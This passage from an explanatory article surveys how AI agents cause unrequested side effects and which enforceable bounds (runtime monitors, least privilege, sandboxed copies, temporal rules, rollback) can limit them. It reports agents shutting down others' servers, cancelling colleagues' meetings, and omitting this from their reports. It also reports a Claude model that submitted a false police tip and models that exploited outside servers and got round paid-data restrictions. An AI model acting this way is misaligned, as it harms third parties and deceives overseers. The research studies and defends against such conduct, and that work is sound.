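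To solve this, they have a model check the agent's actions in a separate step after the run for lasting changes that nobody requested. On three sets of web tasks, this system recorded between 2 and 20 side effects per 1,000 runs for Fara-7B and GPT-5. GPT-5 had the highest figure, on WebTailBench. The system judges from screenshots and the agent's actions, so it can miss a change that never appeared on screen.

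### Taking resources from other people's work

The highest rates come from a test in which the agent's task conflicts with somebody else's. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, September 2026) contains 268 cases in which a program or booking already holds a resource that the agent needs. The researchers confirmed that the agent's task in each case works when the resource is free and fails when it is occupied. They ran 17 models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, through the coding tools Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode.

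In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task but the existing task failed. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to start a training job on a graphics processor that was serving another model. It shut down the server and reported only that the training was running. In another, Qwen3.8-Max had to book a room for a client meeting of eight people. The only suitable room was booked for a team's recurring meeting, so the agent cancelled that meeting and reported that the client meeting was booked.

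The table separates deliberate interference, which a language model identified from the record of the run, from completed takeovers, which fixed tests confirmed.

| Conflict | Example | Deliberate interference | Agent succeeded, other task failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one can have it | a named room that is already booked | 84.0% | 48.6% |
| Silent overwriting | a planner that accepts two incompatible commitments | 69.4% | 54.3% |
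| Lock or reservation | a booking with a cancellation fee | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Limited pool | a shared balance that can't cover both | 51.0% | 46.5% |
| Slower for everyone | processor time | 27.3% | 13.9% |

Across combinations of model and coding tool, takeover rates ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both in Claude Code. Xie and colleagues describe the benchmark as a stress test, and it does not estimate how often takeovers happen in ordinary use, where most tasks involve no conflict. The agents had full permission to stop other programs and no information about who owned them, so an agent might have assumed that a leftover process belonged to its user.

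That possibility was a reason to ask, but the agents rarely did. They explicitly recognized the conflict in 64.7% of runs and deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those. In runs where an agent reported the conflict, it left the decision to the user only 19.4% of the time.

The default instructions contained no bound, so Xie and colleagues also tested instructions that told the agent it was working in a shared space and should "avoid affecting existing processes or workloads". The takeover rate fell by about 6 percentage points, to 38.2%. The added instruction covered nearly everything the agents went on to break, and they noticed the conflicts about as often as before. The missing bound therefore accounted for only a minority of these agents' takeovers.

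Users can't rely on the agent's account to find such damage. In 31.9% of the deliberate takeovers that Xie and colleagues examined, the agent's final message omitted both the conflict and what the agent had done about it.

### A false tip on a real website

Every test described so far ran in a copy or a simulation, or on low-stakes tasks. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers effects on real websites. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18 the model reached a page with a police tip form about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia.

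Claude claimed on the form to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's instructions. They told Claude never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, make a purchase or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

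This bound was a list of forbidden actions, so it allowed any action that nobody had thought to list. The ban on destructive submissions was more general, but it left the model to judge whether a made-up tip is destructive. An authorization set would have blocked the tip by default, but it would have been hard to write because nobody knew in advance which pages the model would visit or which tasks it would invent there. A ban on submitting forms would have been easy to state, but it would have excluded many harmless tasks, since a search box is often a form too.

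The same report describes Claude models that exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

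## Which bounds can be enforced

Turning off internet access prevents every forbidden action online, but it also prevents every task that needs a website. A more selective bound needs a mechanism that can distinguish forbidden actions from permitted ones. The mechanism can examine a program before it runs, check each action as the agent attempts it, or inspect the results before anyone relies on them.

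### Reading a program and watching it run

Suppose an agent writes a script to tidy the calendar, and the user wants to know in advance whether the script will ever release room 204. No general procedure can answer this for every script, for the same reason that none can decide every triple in separation logic. Consider a script that first runs a program P, which leaves the calendar alone, and then releases the room. The script releases the room if and only if P finishes, so a procedure that could answer the user's question for every script would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem extends this argument to other questions about what programs do. According to GrammaTech, which makes program-analysis software, it applies to "just about any interesting property of a program".

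Some scripts are still easy to judge, such as one that only adds two numbers. A checker can also reject every script it can't judge.

Blocking a forbidden action is much easier than predicting whether a program will take it. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a rule that a program may never write to cells 0 to 511, which stand for the part of a disk that starts the computer. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will obey this rule just from its text. But a monitor can enforce the rule by comparing each attempted write with the protected cells and stopping the program if one matches. It can do this without determining whether the program would have broken the rule on other inputs.

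The computer scientist Fred Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor of this kind can enforce. The monitor sees the steps of one run and can halt it, but has no information about later steps or other possible runs. A rule must therefore meet three conditions:

1. Whether a run breaks the rule depends on that run alone.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can put it right.
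3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. Each one forbids some "bad thing" from ever happening.

"Room 204 stays booked" is a safety property because the step that releases the room violates it. Weld and Etzioni's weaker instruction, `restore`, requires only that the room be booked again at the end. After releasing the room, the agent might rebook it or might stop before doing so. A monitor that can only halt the agent can't make it rebook the room, so it has to forbid the release, which means enforcing the stricter `dont-disturb`.

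"Ana eventually hears about the cancellation" is not a safety property either, because it is never too late to tell her. Halting the agent would not send her the notice. A monitor that can also insert actions could enforce some rules like this, for example by sending the notice itself.

A monitor cannot enforce even some safety properties. If Ana must hear within ten minutes, the rule is broken when the tenth minute ends without her hearing, and stopping the agent does not prevent that. Hamlen and Schneider, with Greg Morrisett, later showed that Schneider's three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a monitor cannot enforce some rules that meet them.

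To work in practice, Schneider's approach also needs a monitor that can stop the agent, receives every relevant step, and is out of the agent's reach. A ban on sending messages, for example, has to cover every way of sending one, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". If a calendar's server emails the guests when an event is cancelled, the ban has to cover `cancel` too.

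### Bounds that compare several runs

Some bounds fail Schneider's first condition. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference, which requires that what one group of users does has no effect on what another group can see. Let w be a sequence of commands from various users, and let p(w) be the same sequence without the commands from group G. If out(w, u) is what user u sees after w, then G does not interfere with group G′ when

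out(w, u) = out(p(w), u) for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

A narrower version removes only certain commands. For the meeting, one could require that the agent's commands other than `cancel(12 May)` have no effect on what Ben sees. This covers indirect effects that nobody has listed. If renaming the series led the server to email Ben, the calendar would fail the requirement because the command would have changed what he sees.

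Noninterference can also express a ban on disclosure. Suppose the agent reads Ben's private notes, then writes to Ana that they can discuss the budget another time. If it would have written the same message whatever the notes contained, it has disclosed nothing about them. If it mentioned the budget because the notes did, it has told Ana something about their contents. Ana gets the same message in both cases, so a monitor can't tell the cases apart by watching one run.

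A monitor can still prevent the disclosure by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider's example is a ban on sending any message after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. In the meeting example, this rule would keep the contents of the notes out of the agent's messages, but it would also stop the agent from telling Ana that the meeting is canceled.

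### Permitted files, fields and tools

The principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, gives each user or program only the access its task requires. For an agent, this means listing the files, fields and tools it may use, and checking each call against the list before it runs. SABENCH used such lists to score writes afterwards, but the same lists can also block writes before they run.

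If the agent only has permission for `cancel(12 May)`, it can't directly cancel the 19 May meeting, move a meeting or rename the series, however badly it misunderstands the request. Like any bound on writes, this permission doesn't limit what the calendar or a hidden workflow does in response. It also requires a calendar that supports such specific permissions. Many systems can only grant or refuse access to a whole file or calendar, so, as Schneider observes, the enforced rule often only approximates the one people want.

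*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of the reports that recorded where the harm occurred, 42% involved files outside the project the agent was working on. Limiting which folders the agent could access could have prevented much of that harm, but an agent can also damage files it needs to access. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all the project's code.

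A permission also depends on the action reaching the item the agent intends. In another of the reports, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder, because "~" stands for that folder on the command line. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested simple programs that check commands and edits before they take effect.

For shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, the checker tests whether the command is well formed, whether the program it names exists, and whether that program accepts the options given. On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two checks caught half of the invalid commands. All the false alarms came from the third check, which relies on help pages that the checker could not always parse correctly. Leaving one ambiguous type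 of option unchecked reduced the false alarm rate to 7.0% without missing any more invalid commands.

For edits to program files, the outcome depended on how the agent specified the place to change. When it gave line numbers and someone had since added or removed a line above, 99.1% of the edits damaged the file without an error message. When it quoted the exact text to replace, the edit failed if that text no longer matched. Similarly, "cancel the second entry" in a calendar can cancel the wrong meeting after someone adds an earlier one, whereas "cancel Planning on 12 May at 10:00" either finds the right meeting or fails.

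These checks show that an action is valid, but Althoubi points out that they do not show whether it is the right one. For example, a well-formed command to delete the wrong file passes them.

### Working on a copy

Comparing states reveals damage only after it has happened. To prevent this, the agent can work on a copy, and someone can review the differences before they reach the original. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes how to do this without duplicating everything. The agent's copy and the original share all unchanged files, and the first write to a file creates a private version of it. *Sandlock* (2026) uses a similar method, and at the end of the run the captured changes can be applied to the real files, discarded or stored for later.

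The original files are guaranteed to stay as they were until somebody releases the agent's changes. As with the sandbox that Wu and colleagues used, nobody has to predict the effects. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that also shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo the change. They tested it on 11 tasks with a hidden destructive side effect. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of them. In the other 3, it mistook the damage for part of the task, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less.

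A separate record of changes matters because agents' own accounts of what they did are unreliable. In 68% of the public reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent had carried on as if nothing was wrong.

For the meeting, the agent would cancel 12 May in a copy of the calendar. If the copy includes the notes and runs the same rules as the original, the reviewer will see that the room is free and Ben's notes are gone. Without those rules, the reviewer will see one harmless change, and the others will happen when the cancellation is applied to the original. A hosted calendar's rules belong to the provider, so the user may not be able to copy them. The copy must also hold outgoing mail instead of sending it. The original may also change during the review, for instance if Ben adds notes that the reviewer never sees.

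### Limits on number and cost

A limit on quantity is one of the easiest bounds to state. The monitor keeps a running total and blocks any action that would push it over the limit. Sandlock can limit how much an agent's copy of the files may grow, and a program that reaches the limit gets the ordinary error for a full disk.

The total can't exceed the limit, but the agent can still make the wrong change. A limit of one cancellation protects the rest of the series if the agent cancels the right date, 12 May, but it also permits the agent to cancel 19 May instead. The limit's effect also depends on its unit. If the calendar has a command that cancels a whole series, using it here would count as one under a limit on commands but as four under a limit on cancelled dates.

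Limits work best when combined with other bounds. Schneider shows that several monitors can run at once, in which case the agent must satisfy all their rules. For example, a list that permits only `cancel(12 May)` protects the other dates, and a limit of one cancellation protects the guests, who might otherwise get a second notice if the agent repeated the call.

Counting is harder when a response goes missing. If an agent's request to pay an invoice times out, the payment may or may not have gone through. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, points out that the agent cannot work out which by reasoning, because it receives the same message either way. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, have the agent's software check the state before it tries again. They also attach a key to each request, so that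 a server that supports such keys carries out repeated requests only once. In Wang's tests with three families of models, tools with such protections reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points. A spending limit should count a payment with an unknown outcome as spent until someone has checked.

### Rules about order

Many instructions concern the order of actions, such as confirming before deleting. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for such rules. For the meeting, a rule in its language could read

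Before(cancel(date = d₁), True, action_confirmed(date = d₂), d₁ = d₂).

In words, if the agent cancels a date at step t, it must have recorded the user's approval for that same date at some earlier step t′. `True` means the rule applies to every date.

Agent-C keeps a record of the agent's calls, with their inputs and results. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record, translates the record and the rules into logical formulas, and uses a solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C blocks the call and the model has to propose another. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complies with the rules before Agent-C allows a call, it still complies after the call.

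The language also has `After` rules, such as "notify the guests after cancelling". Schneider's result explains why these are weaker. A record with a cancellation and no notice can still comply if the notice comes later, so Agent-C doesn't block anything under such a rule until the agent tries to finish. It can then mark the run as having ended in error, but the guests still haven't been notified. The proof that whole runs comply covers only runs that end without this mark.

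Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 165 simulated customer service tasks, 115 for a shop and 50 for an airline. "Completed" means that the agent finished the task and followed every rule.

| Model and setting | Followed the rules: alone | With Agent-C | Completed: alone | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
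| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The 100% figures are expected given the proof, since the test measured compliance with the policies that Agent-C was enforcing. The completion rates are more informative. Agents finished more often with the monitor, even though it refused some of their calls, probably because a refusal steered the model toward the step it had skipped. The gain was largest for the weakest model in the table, so it may be smaller for today's best models.

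The guarantee concerns the record, so the confirmation rule protects the user only if the recorded approval is genuine. Kamath and colleagues also assume that nothing else changes the tools' data while the agent works, which is false of a shared calendar. The confirmation rule accepts an approval from any earlier step, so if the user approves the cancellation and Ben then attaches his notes, the old approval still counts.

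### Permissions that change during a conversation

An approval can go out of date when the user changes their mind or the facts change. Asking the user to approve everything again after each change is safe but tiresome. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works out which approvals a change affects and leaves the others in force.

The graph has nodes for what the user has authorized, facts from trusted sources, and the consequences of these. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first, and each node has a version number. Suppose the user has set a $100 limit for passenger B's ticket, and the fare is $80. The payment depends on both, and the agent may book. If the fare rises to $120, the payment node and everything that depends on it become invalid. The system asks the user to raise the limit for B but leaves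 the approval for passenger A unchanged.

Before each action that changes something, the system either authorizes the action, blocks it for breaking a business rule that the user can't override, or requests the smallest set of missing facts and approvals. It checks the version numbers again just before the action runs.

Some consequences need their own approval. If a customer pays for a $348 flight with a nonrefundable $500 certificate, the customer loses $152, and the system requires agreement to that loss as well as to the payment. For the meeting, "cancelling deletes nothing" could be a consequence that depends on no notes being attached. When Ben attaches his notes, that consequence becomes invalid and the agent needs approval for the deletion, but its permission to notify Ana stays in force. This works only if somebody has specified that cancelling a date deletes its notes.

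Wang, Wang and colleagues tested their method with three models on 164 simulated airline and shop tasks. Across all three models, it reduced the number of tasks with an unsafe write from 75 to 8, while three competing methods left between 41 and 45. It also had the highest share of tasks completed safely in five of the six combinations of model and setting. Removing the separate approval for consequences raised the number of airline tasks with an unsafe write from 6 to 18, so a good part of the benefit came from telling users how an action would affect them, as well as what it would do.

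They also prove that every check ends in exactly one of the three decisions, assuming the specification, the facts and the record of approvals can be trusted. A correct decision under an incomplete specification can still permit an unsafe write. The tests used language models as the users, so they don't measure whether people would get tired of answering questions.

### Rollback

Databases group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this to agents. A task's changes become final only if the task's conditions hold and nothing protected has changed. Otherwise the system reverses the changes, or compensates for those it can't reverse by taking further action to offset them.

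The guarantees a system can provide depend on the kind of effect. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes effects that the system can hold back, effects that it can reverse, and irreversible effects. When a task succeeds, the system releases the held effects and makes the reversible ones final. When a task fails, the system never releases the held effects, and it reverses the others where it can. Irreversible actions have to wait until the task is ready to become final.

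In the meeting example, the agent's email to Ana can wait in a queue, and a room booking is reversible unless another team takes the room first. But if the server emails the guests about every cancellation, `cancel` is irreversible and should come last. Someone who doesn't know about those emails might classify it as reversible because the calendar also has a `reinstate` command. Rollback would then restore the meeting, but Ana would already have the cancellation notice. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore limit their result to irreversible actions that somebody has classified correctly.

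*Cordon* (2026) draws a similar line, promising full rollback only for local data that it can restore. Once an effect has left the system, the system can only record it or compensate for it. Compensation can add side effects of its own. If the agent sends a second email to withdraw the first, Ana has two messages and may not know which to believe. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

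### Messages, disclosures and reactions

Restoring a state requires a record of it and the ability to put it back. A company usually has both for its own room bookings, but neither for what Ana remembers or has promised other people. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 40% of the cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable, mostly because files had no backup. Better backups would fix that, but they would not help with the leaked passwords in the same reports, which "cannot be unread".

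Comparing states before and after an action also fails to detect disclosure. An agent that reads a private file and passes on its contents leaves the file unchanged. The comparison may show a new entry in the sent-mail folder, but the entry looks the same whether or not the message revealed anything. To detect the disclosure, one would have to compare different runs, as noninterference requires.

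Other people react after the comparison, and their reactions depend on choices they have not yet made. Once Ana gets the notice, she may give her Tuesday morning to a client. If the agent reinstates the meeting the next day, every field in the calendar will match the old copy, but Ana will have two appointments at 10:00.

For effects like these, the bound has to apply before the message is sent. "No message goes out until the user has approved it" is a safety property, and software that controls the outgoing mail can enforce it. The user still has to judge what the message will reveal and what people will do when they read it.

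The table compares the bounds by when a check is possible, what each one assumes and which effects it leaves uncovered.

| Bound | When a check is possible | What it assumes | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that a program never changes an item | before the run, for some programs only | the proof covers the real code and everything it calls | programs that the checker can't settle |
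| Permitted files, fields and tools | before each call | every write passes through the check | damage within the permitted area, and effects of other systems' rules |
| Valid command or edit | before each call | information about the programs and files is current | valid actions that nobody wanted |
| Isolated copy with review | after the run, before release | the copy behaves like the original and includes what matters | disclosures, and differences that the reviewer overlooks |
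| Limit on number or cost | before each call | the total includes every relevant action, even those with unknown outcomes | the wrong choice within the limit |
| Order of actions | before each call | the record is accurate and nobody else changes the data | later steps that the agent never takes |
| Approvals tied to current facts | before each call | the specification lists the consequences and the approvals are genuine | consequences missing from the specification |
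| Rollback | after the action | someone kept the old state and can restore it | messages, disclosures and people's reactions |
| Noninterference | by proof, or by comparing runs | the description of the system includes everything the other person can see | anything that person learns outside the system |
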